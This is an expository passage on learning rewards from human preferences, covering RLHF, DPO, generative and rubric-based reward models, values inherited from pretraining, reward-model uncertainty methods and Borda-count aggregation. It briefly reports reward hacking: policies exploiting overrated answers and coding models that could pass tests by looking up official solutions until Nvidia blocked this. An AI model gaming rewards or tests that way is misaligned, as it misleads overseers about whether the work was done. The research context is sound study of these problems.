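Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a deep network could learn a reward from comparisons with a modest amount of human time. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Learning From Human Preferences*, describes a motive close to Russell's, that people should not have to write goal functions by hand. The researchers also noted that their method could count as a special case of the assistance game, one where the human can only state preferences.

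The experiments used simulated robots and Atari video games. While one network learned to act, the system cut its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and showed them to a person in pairs. The person could prefer either clip, call them equally good or decline to compare them. A second network assigned a reward to each moment, and the researchers added up the rewards in each clip and applied Bradley and Terry's formula to the totals. (Knox and colleagues later questioned this use of summed reward.) The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, so the researchers rescaled them to an average of zero. The first network kept acting while the person compared clips and the system refitted the reward.

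Christiano and colleagues measured success by each task's true reward, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true one, perhaps because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward.

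The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. Training on simulated judgments worked as well as training on the true score, or nearly as well, in Pong and BeamRider, but never did in Space Invaders or Breakout. Human judgments usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In Qbert, the system trained on human judgments never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human judgments worked better than the true score. A car that drives at random rarely passes another, so it rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress towards passing. All the results with human judges come from single runs, so small differences between human and simulated judges may be due to chance.

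The method is most useful for behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily define. A simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons to do repeated backflips and land upright, and it isn't clear how anyone would write a reward function for that. The researchers made these comparisons themselves in under an hour. Contractors on the standard tasks took three to five seconds per comparison, and 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, roughly the same as the computing.

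When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the results were poor. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The clips came from an agent that had barely begun to learn, so the reward network had no data on the situations a better player would reach.

### From robots to language

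OpenAI began applying the method to language models in 2019, and by 2022 both OpenAI and Anthropic were using it to train general assistants. People compared complete replies instead of short clips. The reward networks of 2017 had learned only from the task at hand, whereas the new ones started as pretrained language models.

The datasets also grew. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of about 77,000 and 850,000 comparisons. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models of 2025 learned from 26 million pairs that people and AI systems had curated together. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so 26 million choices carry at most about three megabytes, the size of a photograph. Language models are pretrained on far more data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pretrained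 its models on more than 32 trillion tokens. A reward model therefore gets most of what it encodes from text that nobody labelled with preferences.

### A reward inside the policy

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a fact about the last stage of RLHF, with its KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy π₀. For any reward r, the best possible policy is

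π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy thus keeps the starting probabilities and multiplies each by an amount that grows with the reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between two answers' rewards, and Bradley and Terry's formula depends only on that difference. DPO puts the difference into the usual loss and trains the policy directly. An answer's implicit reward is high if training has made the answer more likely than it was at the start.

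In the earlier example, a policy starts out choosing evenly between two answers and ends up choosing the first nine times in ten. With β equal to 1, the first answer has an implicit reward of ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and the second has ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. The gap of 2.2 corresponds to a 90% chance that people prefer the first. With β at 0.1, the same change in behaviour implies a gap of only 0.22 and a 55% chance, because a weak penalty lets the policy change a lot for a small gain in reward.

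DPO is simpler than training two networks. Engineers lose the separate reward model that Leike and colleagues wanted to test on its own, but they can still calculate the implicit reward of any answer. The same formula works for language models that were never trained with DPO. Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, one can treat any language model as if it had been trained from any other on some reward, and the formula recovers that reward up to a constant for each prompt.

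### Critiques before verdicts

A head that outputs one number has to judge an answer in a single pass. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write, and uses it to produce a critique before the verdict. For two answers A and B, the probability of a critique c followed by a verdict v is

P(c, v | x, A, B) = P(c | x, A, B) · P(v | x, A, B, c).

Writing an assessment before scoring lets the network work out what matters in each case. When it compares two computer programs, for example, it can check the logic before the comments. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train a large language model to do this. The model writes about the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. Nvidia chose this design because several earlier studies had found that generative reward models generalise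 better than those that output only a single number.

The weakness is that the training data usually contain only the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that existing methods supervise the second factor in the formula in the hope that a sound critique will follow. With two answers to choose from, a worthless critique still leads to the right verdict half the time, and training then rewards it. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun added another model that reduces the reward when a correct preference follows from flawed reasoning. In a test of 200 training steps, this addition improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark, so bad reasoning behind correct verdicts was doing some harm, though probably not much.

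StepFun's generative model still depends on the Bradley–Terry formula from 1952. It learns from pairs of answers with the same kind of loss as a model that outputs a single number. To score a chatbot's answer, the model compares it with a fixed reference answer and estimates how likely the chatbot's answer is to win. StepFun converts this estimate into a Bradley–Terry win rate and uses that as the reward.

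### Rubrics and AI judges

Some tasks need no learned reward because a program can check the result, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution or by running tests on code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rubrics extend the idea to open-ended work, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. A rubric breaks quality down into explicit criteria, a language model judges the answer on each one, and a formula combines the results into a single reward. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 5 points for mentioning a dangerous drug interaction, 3 for recommending a doctor and 2 for plain language. An answer that mentions the interaction in plain language but doesn't recommend a doctor earns 7 out of 10.

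A language model often writes the rubric too. *RankBuffer* (2026) gave one of DeepSeek's models each query with seven existing answers, ranked from best to worst. The model wrote three to five criteria per query, each with a weight from 1 to 5, and the criteria and their weights stayed fixed for the rest of training. People can read such a rubric and object to it, which they can't do with several thousand network weights. But the criteria are one language model's explanation of a ranking, and a second language model interprets them.

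*Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed and changed only the model that applied it, and the trained policies differed meaningfully. A reward based on written criteria therefore still has a learned part, the judge model's interpretation of those criteria, which developers often treat as an implementation detail.

### What laboratories did in 2026

Developers who release their models' weights describe in technical reports how they divide training between checks and learned judgments. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of training. Human preferences have a smaller and usually later role. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia describes a main stage with verifiable rewards across many kinds of task, then a stage for software engineering, and finally RLHF to improve how the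 model follows instructions and interacts with people. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on Nvidia's next and larger model, describes a single stage with verifiable rewards that covered chat and safety as well as mathematics and code. It also describes a generative reward model, used before reinforcement learning to choose the best of several candidate replies as an example for the language model to imitate.

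Other developers combine several signals. Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, used three for general conversation, which *GLM-5* (2026) compares. Rules are precise but cover only what someone can write as a rule. Single-number reward models are efficient and consistent but easier for the policy to exploit. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more between readings of the same reply. The team also trained on replies by human experts, because models that learn only from model-written text drift towards a wordy, formulaic style. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen team mixed rubric scores and rule-based checks at nine to one when training a model to predict how software environments respond. The rules were meant to tie the reward to objective criteria.

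DeepSeek went furthest by dropping single-number reward models for its V4 models. It uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the policy itself acts as the generative reward model. The same network writes answers and judges them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both abilities together. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations, because the model uses its own reasoning to generalize from them to new tasks.

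A verifiable reward is a fixed objective, as in Russell's standard model. A correct proof or a known numerical answer is nearly as complete an objective as winning at Go, but passing a set of software tests is a less complete one. For example, Nvidia had to delete the later history of each code repository and block several kinds of download so that its model couldn't pass the tests by looking up the official solution.

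Verifiers also can't replace learned rewards in conversation. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separated the effects of the prompts and the reward. The quality of open-ended replies stayed low with a verifier, whatever the prompts, but rose with a reward model as the prompts became more conversational. With the reward model, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat replies, went from 34.3 with mathematics prompts to 61.2 with chat prompts. Training on chat prompts with a reward model also improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics problems with a verifier. Since AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, part of the improvement in chat may reflect preferences that the judge and the reward model share. Still, developers who want good conversation seem to need a learned reward, and as human labels become a smaller part of it, the pretrained model matters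 more.

### Where the comparisons give no evidence

If the comparisons contain no evidence about a feature, the update rule leaves that feature's weight at its starting value. Suppose the vectors in the two-number example had a third number, and the two answers in every pair had the same value for it. The difference z⁺ − z⁻ would be zero in that position, so training would never change the third weight. If that weight started at 0.8, a new answer with a 5 in that position would gain 4 points, outweighing what the network learned about directness and length.

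When training adjusts the whole language model, the vectors change too, so comparisons about other things can shift the scores on untested matters as a side effect. Whether or not they shift, the network returns a definite number. The robot that used inverse reward design kept several possible rewards for lava, but a standard reward model would give lava a single score, and no one could tell from that score that it came from the starting weights.

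### Values from pretraining

Christian and colleagues looked for the influence of the starting model in ten leading reward models from RewardBench, a public ranking. Six were built on Meta's Llama language models and four on Google's Gemma 2. They wrote 54 prompts, half of them versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing, and had each reward model score a list of words as answers. Psychologists had already sorted these words into "agency" words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", which concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", which concern relationships.

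When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the models value agency and communion differently and don't just favour different words. The differences were of medium size, at around 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words. Even for a Llama-based model, communion words outnumbered agency words, by 3.7 to 2.3 on average. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found a similar difference between two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to "Freedom".

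A second list, of moral words, gave less consistent results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. A real difference in values should reverse between the two questions, as it did for agency and communion. The result for authority may therefore reflect little more than how readily each family produces such words.

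Christian and colleagues traced the agency and communion pattern to the language models themselves. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to the words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those that were only pretrained. The researchers then used the implicit-reward formula to calculate what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. They weighted each word by how likely the models were to use it, because the raw formula exaggerates differences between words that neither model would produce. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

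To see whether preference data could remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings. On the collection of 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Both models had moved towards the middle, with the Gemma-based one raising its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based one raising its scores for words like "families". In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data left a smaller gap, and it took about 100,000 to largely remove it.

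A reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that team's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write, and may also preserve its values. In their own runs, Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, so training every weight might have moved the scores further. They also tested mainly one-word answers. A commercial reward model trained on millions of comparisons may well have overcome its starting point on subjects that come up often, but the experiments give less reason to expect this on subjects that its comparisons rarely cover.

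### An unchosen prior

The assistance game requires someone to write down a prior over reward functions. In a reward model, the pretrained network takes over much of that prior's role. It determines which reward functions training can easily reach, how a judgment about one answer affects the scores of others, and what the scores will be where there are no judgments. In one *RewardUQ* design the connection is exact, because penalising the squared distance between the head's weights and their starting values is mathematically the same as putting a bell-curve prior on the weights, centred on those values.

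Meta and Google selected their training text to produce capable language models, and nobody chose this prior for its values. The relative scores of "freedom" and "love" in another company's reward model were an accidental result. A developer who picks Llama over Gemma because it is faster or cheaper also picks a different set of starting values, usually without knowing it. In RLHF, starting values can enter through both the reward model and the policy, because the policy normally begins as a pretrained language model too and the KL penalty keeps it close to where it began.

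The inherited prior also has a great advantage over one that a person could write, because human text is full of people describing what they want, judging one another's goals and excusing one another's mistakes. Pretraining may supply many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a machine needs. Pretraining is probably also a large part of why 77,000 comparisons can produce a reward model that usefully scores answers on almost any subject, when a robot without pretraining needed 900 to learn a backflip.

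Pretraining lacks an essential part of a prior in Russell's sense, a spread of probability over many possible reward functions. It supplies one set of starting weights, which ordinary training turns into one reward function. Even if the comparisons never touched on freedom or love, the network ranks one above the other, and that ranking looks as precise as one supported by thousands of people's judgments.

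## Measuring how unsure a reward model is

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same comparisons about equally well, yet they can give very different scores to answers unlike the ones people compared. Ordinary training keeps only one of these settings, so the finished reward model has no error bar, which would have to be based on how much the settings disagree. Several methods recover some of that disagreement, and some need much more computation than others.

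### Two meanings of 50%

A reward model produces probabilities through the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts that people will choose each of two answers half the time if the model scores them equally. The answers may really be equally good, in which case the uncertainty is aleatoric, and people's choices will keep varying even with more data. Or the scores may be equal by accident because the training data contained nothing relevant, in which case the uncertainty is epistemic. The prediction is 50% in both cases, so it can't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty.

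With several models that all fit the data, we can tell the cases apart. Let p be the probability that one model gives to a person choosing the first answer, and p̄ the average over all the models. The variance of the person's choice splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (variance of p between models) + (average of p(1 − p))

The variance between the models' predictions measures epistemic uncertainty, and the average of p(1 − p), where p is each model's prediction, measures aleatoric uncertainty. If every model predicts 50%, the epistemic term is 0 and the aleatoric term is 0.25. If half the models predict 5% and the other half 95%, the terms are about 0.20 and 0.05. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but in the second, more comparisons of similar answers would show which models were right.

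*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 51% preference and a 99% preference usually get the same training label, which makes the reward model's probabilities less reliable. The paper recommends recording how strong each preference is and training on the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and recorded strengths.

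### Several models instead of one

The most common method is an ensemble. K reward models give each answer K scores, r₁ to r_K. Their average serves as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty:

r = (1/K) Σ r_k, and u = √(Σ (r_k − r)² / (K − 1))

The members of an ensemble differ because engineers start each from different random weights and sometimes train each on a different sample of the data. Training several complete language models takes a lot of compute, so in most ensembles the members share most of one language model and differ only in a small part of it.

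The version that needs the least compute varies only the output head. *RewardUQ* used 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. The language model runs once per answer and all the heads take the same vector as input, so 20 heads need little more compute than one. An optional penalty keeps each head close to its random starting weights, so that the heads stay different where the data do not constrain them.

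Another version gives each ensemble member its own low-rank adapter. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, BA. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has only 128,000. Adapters change the vectors themselves, so members can differ in which features of an answer they pick up as well as in how they score them. This version takes more computation because the language model has to run once for each adapter, and *RewardUQ* used only eight. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier work in which adapter ensembles helped about as much as ensembles of complete models, while ensembles of last layers helped only a little. It also mentions a criticism that the members of ordinary adapter ensembles are too alike.

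Dropout sets a random selection of numbers inside a network to zero. Engineers normally use it only during training, but if they leave it on afterwards, a single trained model gives a slightly different score on each pass. *RewardUQ* applied dropout just before the final layer of a model trained with direct preference optimisation, and calculated the implicit reward under 20 random selections. This avoids training several models, but *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites studies in which dropout approximated the Bayesian posterior poorly.

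### Five scores for two answers

Suppose five ensemble members score answers A and B to the same question.

| Member | A, raw | B, raw | Gap | A, centred | B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 5 | −2.2 | −1.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
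| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Four of the five members score A higher, by broadly similar amounts, yet the raw scores for A have a standard deviation of 3.0. Nearly all of that spread comes from differences in the members' arbitrary zero points, which the usual training loss does not constrain to be the same. A member's zero point can even differ from one prompt to the next.

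Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small penalty on (r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))², which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. They note that without such a step, statistics like the minimum or median across members are meaningless. The centred columns in the table show the result if each pair sums to exactly zero. The standard deviation for A falls from 3.0 to 0.45, though each member ranks the two answers as before. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and warns that people often overlook it.

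The interval for each reward runs from r − c·u to r + c·u, where c sets the width. With c equal to 2, the interval is −0.49 to 1.29 for A and −1.29 to 0.49 for B. These overlap, so the prediction is unconfident by the rule in *RewardUQ*. The gap of 0.8 between the average rewards implies a 69% chance that people prefer A. Using the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's raises this to 93%, and using the bottom of A's and the top of B's lowers it to 27%. A is probably better, but people could still choose B.

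Five scores are also too few to measure a spread accurately. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error in the variance estimated from K members as √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members and still 32% for 20. The formula assumes that the members are independent draws from the right distribution.

### A posterior over the last layer

A Bayesian linear head needs only one model. The language model stays fixed, and the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector z, as in the simplest ordinary reward model. The difference is that each weight has a prior, a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/λ. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell curve centred on the most probable weights. If moving away from those weights quickly makes the fit worse, the curve is narrow, and if it makes little difference, the curve is wide.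 In symbols,

H = λI + Σ s · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ, and u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Here I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over all the comparisons, and s is p(1 − p), which is largest when the comparison is close (p near 1/2). *RewardUQ* drops s, because keeping it would mean recalculating the whole sum whenever new data changed the weights. Its u therefore measures relative uncertainty, which c scales.

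H records how much evidence the comparisons give about each direction in the space of vectors. Suppose each vector has two numbers, λ is 1 and s is left out. In each of 99 comparisons, the two answers differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An answer with the vector (2, 0) has an uncertainty of 2/√100, or 0.2. An answer with the vector (0, 5) has an uncertainty of 5, because no comparison tested the second number. A standard reward model would not show how little evidence is behind the second answer's score.

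This also takes little compute. According to Hahami and colleagues, it requires one pass through the language model plus a calculation that grows with the square of the vector's length. For a vector of 4,000 numbers, that calculation takes about 16 million multiplications, far fewer than running the language model.

Yang and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to adapter weights instead of a head, using the gradient of the reward in place of z. They do this after ordinary training, so the reward model keeps its existing scores and gains a variance for each. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead infers a posterior over the reward from a few examples supplied when someone uses the model.

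Treating every weight in a network this way is much harder, because describing how the uncertainties of a million weights are related takes a table of a trillion numbers. Zhou and Biyik first train the network briefly in the ordinary way, find the few directions in which its weights moved most, and keep a posterior over those directions only. After every comparison, they update the posterior with a Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track hidden quantities from noisy measurements. Of all these designs, this one is closest to the assistance game, in which the robot revises its belief each time the human acts. On simulated control tasks, which are very different from judging free text, the method matched or beat four other Bayesian deep learning methods on calibration and on the number of comparisons needed, and it ran much faster.

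### Networks that predict a variance

A reward model's head can output a mean and a variance for each reward. Training treats the reward as a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and variance, then applies Bradley and Terry's formula. A higher variance pulls the predicted preference towards 50%. If two answers' mean rewards differ by 1, a variance of 3 in that difference lowers the prediction from 73% to about 66%. The head therefore learns to give a high variance to answers whose comparisons have unpredictable results.

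*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) has the head predict quantiles of the reward instead, and uses them to reduce the training signal from noisy answers.

A predicted variance captures aleatoric uncertainty but little of the uncertainty that comes from missing data. The same weights produce the variance and the reward, so for an unfamiliar kind of answer the variance may be as wrong as the reward. Some designers therefore train an ensemble of heads that each predict a reward and a variance. The predicted variances measure noise in the judgments, and the disagreement between heads measures the uncertainty from missing data.

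### Calibration and its blind spot

A reward model is well calibrated if people choose the favoured answer 80% of the time in the pairs where the model predicts 80%, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins and calculate

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |actual frequency − average prediction|

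Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 90% and are right 80% of the time, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 60% and are right 60% of the time. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

For Russell's purposes, u should be higher for answers that the model scores wrongly than for those it scores correctly. A low calibration error does not guarantee this. If the answers in each pair come in random order, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but useless.

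Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this directly. They built ensembles from one small language model, giving each member a new random final layer and then training all its weights on people's comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated. Checking whether disagreement between members marked real errors required the true preference probability for each pair, but human labels record only a choice. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth and drew artificial labels from them. They then trained ensembles on part of this artificial dataset and could calculate the error on every pair.

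The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The members sometimes agreed closely on a wrong prediction. Using the ensemble's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label also worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the network stays close to the pretrained model, but if they are right, this also limits how much the members can disagree. The result might have been better in open conversation, since summarising posts is a fairly narrow task.

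### Comparing the methods in 2026

Later researchers mostly picked one method and used it without checking how good its uncertainty estimates were. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compared four methods under the same procedure: ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. It started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and from Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already tuned for reward modelling. The adapter and dropout methods were tested only up to 4 billion weights because of the computation they required. The researchers trained every combination on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested it on RewardBench, which covers ordinary and difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

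Besides the usual calibration error, they measured how far, on average, the actual frequency of a preference falls outside the predicted bounds, counting zero where it falls inside them. A model can pass that test by giving very wide bounds. The researchers therefore ranked the methods by a score that rewards confident predictions when they are right and penalises them when they are wrong, where confident means that the two intervals do not overlap:

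score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are how many of each were confident. A model that gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right (400 confidently) and 200 wrong (40 confidently) scores 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37. Narrower intervals raise both terms, so they improve the score only if the model becomes more confident mainly in its correct predictions.

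The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave the language model fixed did much better when they started from a Skywork model, whose vectors already reflect what people prefer. With a general Qwen3 model as the starting point, adapters and dropout did better than these methods because they also train the language model and can improve the vectors. Most earlier work started from general models, and the researchers conclude that much of it would have benefited from a better starting model.

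Larger models gave diminishing returns. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off with size, and confident correct predictions increased faster than confident mistakes decreased. The researchers attribute the weaker gains to overconfidence in the larger models. Most of the smaller models' predictions stayed near 50%. Calibration errors were generally below 0.10 and errors in the bounds below 0.04, but the bounds from the ensemble of heads became much less reliable on the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model.

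These results look more encouraging than those of Gleave and Irving, but they address a somewhat different question. The 2022 ensembles were also well calibrated, so good calibration is not an advance. The ranking score tests whether confidence goes with correct predictions, but it compares each prediction with one label, so it can't distinguish a mistake from a close comparison where the label happened to favor the other response. Part of the gain from the Skywork models may also come with a drawback, because a head on a fixed Skywork model measures only the uncertainty left by its own training data. It treats everything the language model learned from Skywork's 26 million preference pairs as certain.

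The researchers also chose not to test the estimates inside a reinforcement learning loop, to judge their quality separately from the complications of training a policy. This makes the comparison cleaner, but RewardBench's answers were not written to exploit these particular reward models. Training pushes a policy toward answers that the reward model scores too highly, and good error bars matter most for those answers.

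### Building uncertainty into the reward

A design from the same month changes the form of the reward itself. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026), the reward is

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

where θ measures how strongly an answer shows each of about a thousand features, and Φ gives the value of each feature across all answers. None of these numbers can be negative, and the priors push most of them towards zero. Suppose an answer has θ = (2, 1, 3) and Φ = (1.5, 0.2, 0), and the third feature responds mainly to length. The reward is 3.2, and length adds nothing to it. The model learns a distribution for each number instead of a single value. The spread in θ represents noise in judgments of a particular answer, and the spread in Φ represents uncertainty about what people value in general.

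With a small Gemma model and 40,000 comparisons, this design was more accurate than a standard reward model, scoring 74.2% instead of 68.8% on held-out data and 72.5% instead of 64.5% on RewardBench. An ordinary ensemble scored 69.9% and 65.2%. The design also did better when the researchers deliberately corrupted a quarter of the labels. On a test set in which the worse answers are longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. A reward model that was already strong improved much less, from 93.1% to 93.6% on RewardBench. For a model with 8 billion weights, training took 1.3% longer.

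Duan and colleagues then used the reward to train a Llama assistant. GPT-4.1 rated the new assistant's answers better than the original's in 50% of cases and worse in 22%, with the rest tied. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which assistant wrote each, and favoured the new assistant by a smaller margin, 51% to 31%. The new assistant scored higher than the original on five of eight standard tests and lower on the other three.

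These are good results for the reward's accuracy and its resistance to superficial features, but weaker evidence about its uncertainty. Pushing useless features to zero could produce the same gains even if the spreads in θ and Φ were only weakly related to the model's errors.

### Members that are wrong together

Each of these methods measures uncertainty only among the reward functions that its network can represent and its training can reach. If the language model's vectors contain no information about something people care about, no head can take it into account, and adding heads will not reveal the omission. The Bayesian linear head has the same limit. Its uncertainty grows as a vector gets farther from the evidence, but if the language model gives a harmful new answer nearly the same vector as a familiar good one, u will be small.

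Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much uncertainty goes undetected when reward models share a base model. They pretrained the same language model five times from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. The researchers then took the answer that one reward model scored highest in a batch of new answers and scored it with the others. Models from the same pretraining run also tended to score it too highly, while models from other runs gave it significantly lower scores. The gap remained in larger models.

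Ensembles from separate pretraining runs are therefore better at exposing mistakes, but few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model five times. The five members in this study were still trained on text from the same source and on the same human comparisons, and all five sometimes gave high scores to a long reply that did not answer the question. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect dropout to have the same problem and suggest methods that account for distance from the training data, such as the Gaussian processes of Chu and Ghahramani.

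A shared language model can have much the same effect as a prior of zero in the assistance game, without anyone deciding to rule out a goal. If 20 reward heads on one Llama model all inherit its ranking of "freedom" above "love", their scores will agree closely and the measured uncertainty will be low, even if nobody ever compared the two words.

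## When people disagree about what is better

All the models in an ensemble can give an answer the same score even when that score reflects the preferences of few of the people who supplied the comparisons. Developers usually pool the judgments of many people, and the reward model is trained on the two answers and the choice between them, but not on who made it.

Suppose an assistant can answer a question in two ways, A and B. Measured in the same units for everyone, A is better than B by 1 for 60% of people and worse by 10 for the other 40%. Choosing A over B changes average welfare by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. But if people always pick the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and more comparisons only make that estimate more precise. Training the assistant on these scores then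 steers it towards A.

If people make mistakes, their choices can reflect the size of the loss. Suppose everyone chooses by Bradley and Terry's formula with β equal to 1. The 60% who prefer A have little at stake and pick it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who prefer B almost never pick A. A then wins 44% of comparisons, and the reward model favours B. With β equal to 5, the 60% make fewer mistakes, so A wins nearly 60% of comparisons and the reward model favours A.

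### The voting rule in the training loss

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

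They proved that standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from an old voting system. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other options. The proof starts from the point where training can no longer lower the loss. There, for every option a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(people prefer a to c), where both sums run over every other option c.

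The left side adds up the wins the model predicts for a, and the right side adds up the wins a actually had. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, so options that win more often overall must get higher scores.

This can reverse the result of a direct vote. For example, with a third answer, C, 60% of people might rank the answers A, B, C while the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
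|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most people still prefer A to B, but the fitted reward is now about 0.3 higher for B. The change happens to help here, because B is better on average, but it came from adding an answer that is nobody's first choice. In RLHF, a chatbot usually writes the answers that people compare, so the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers it wrote.

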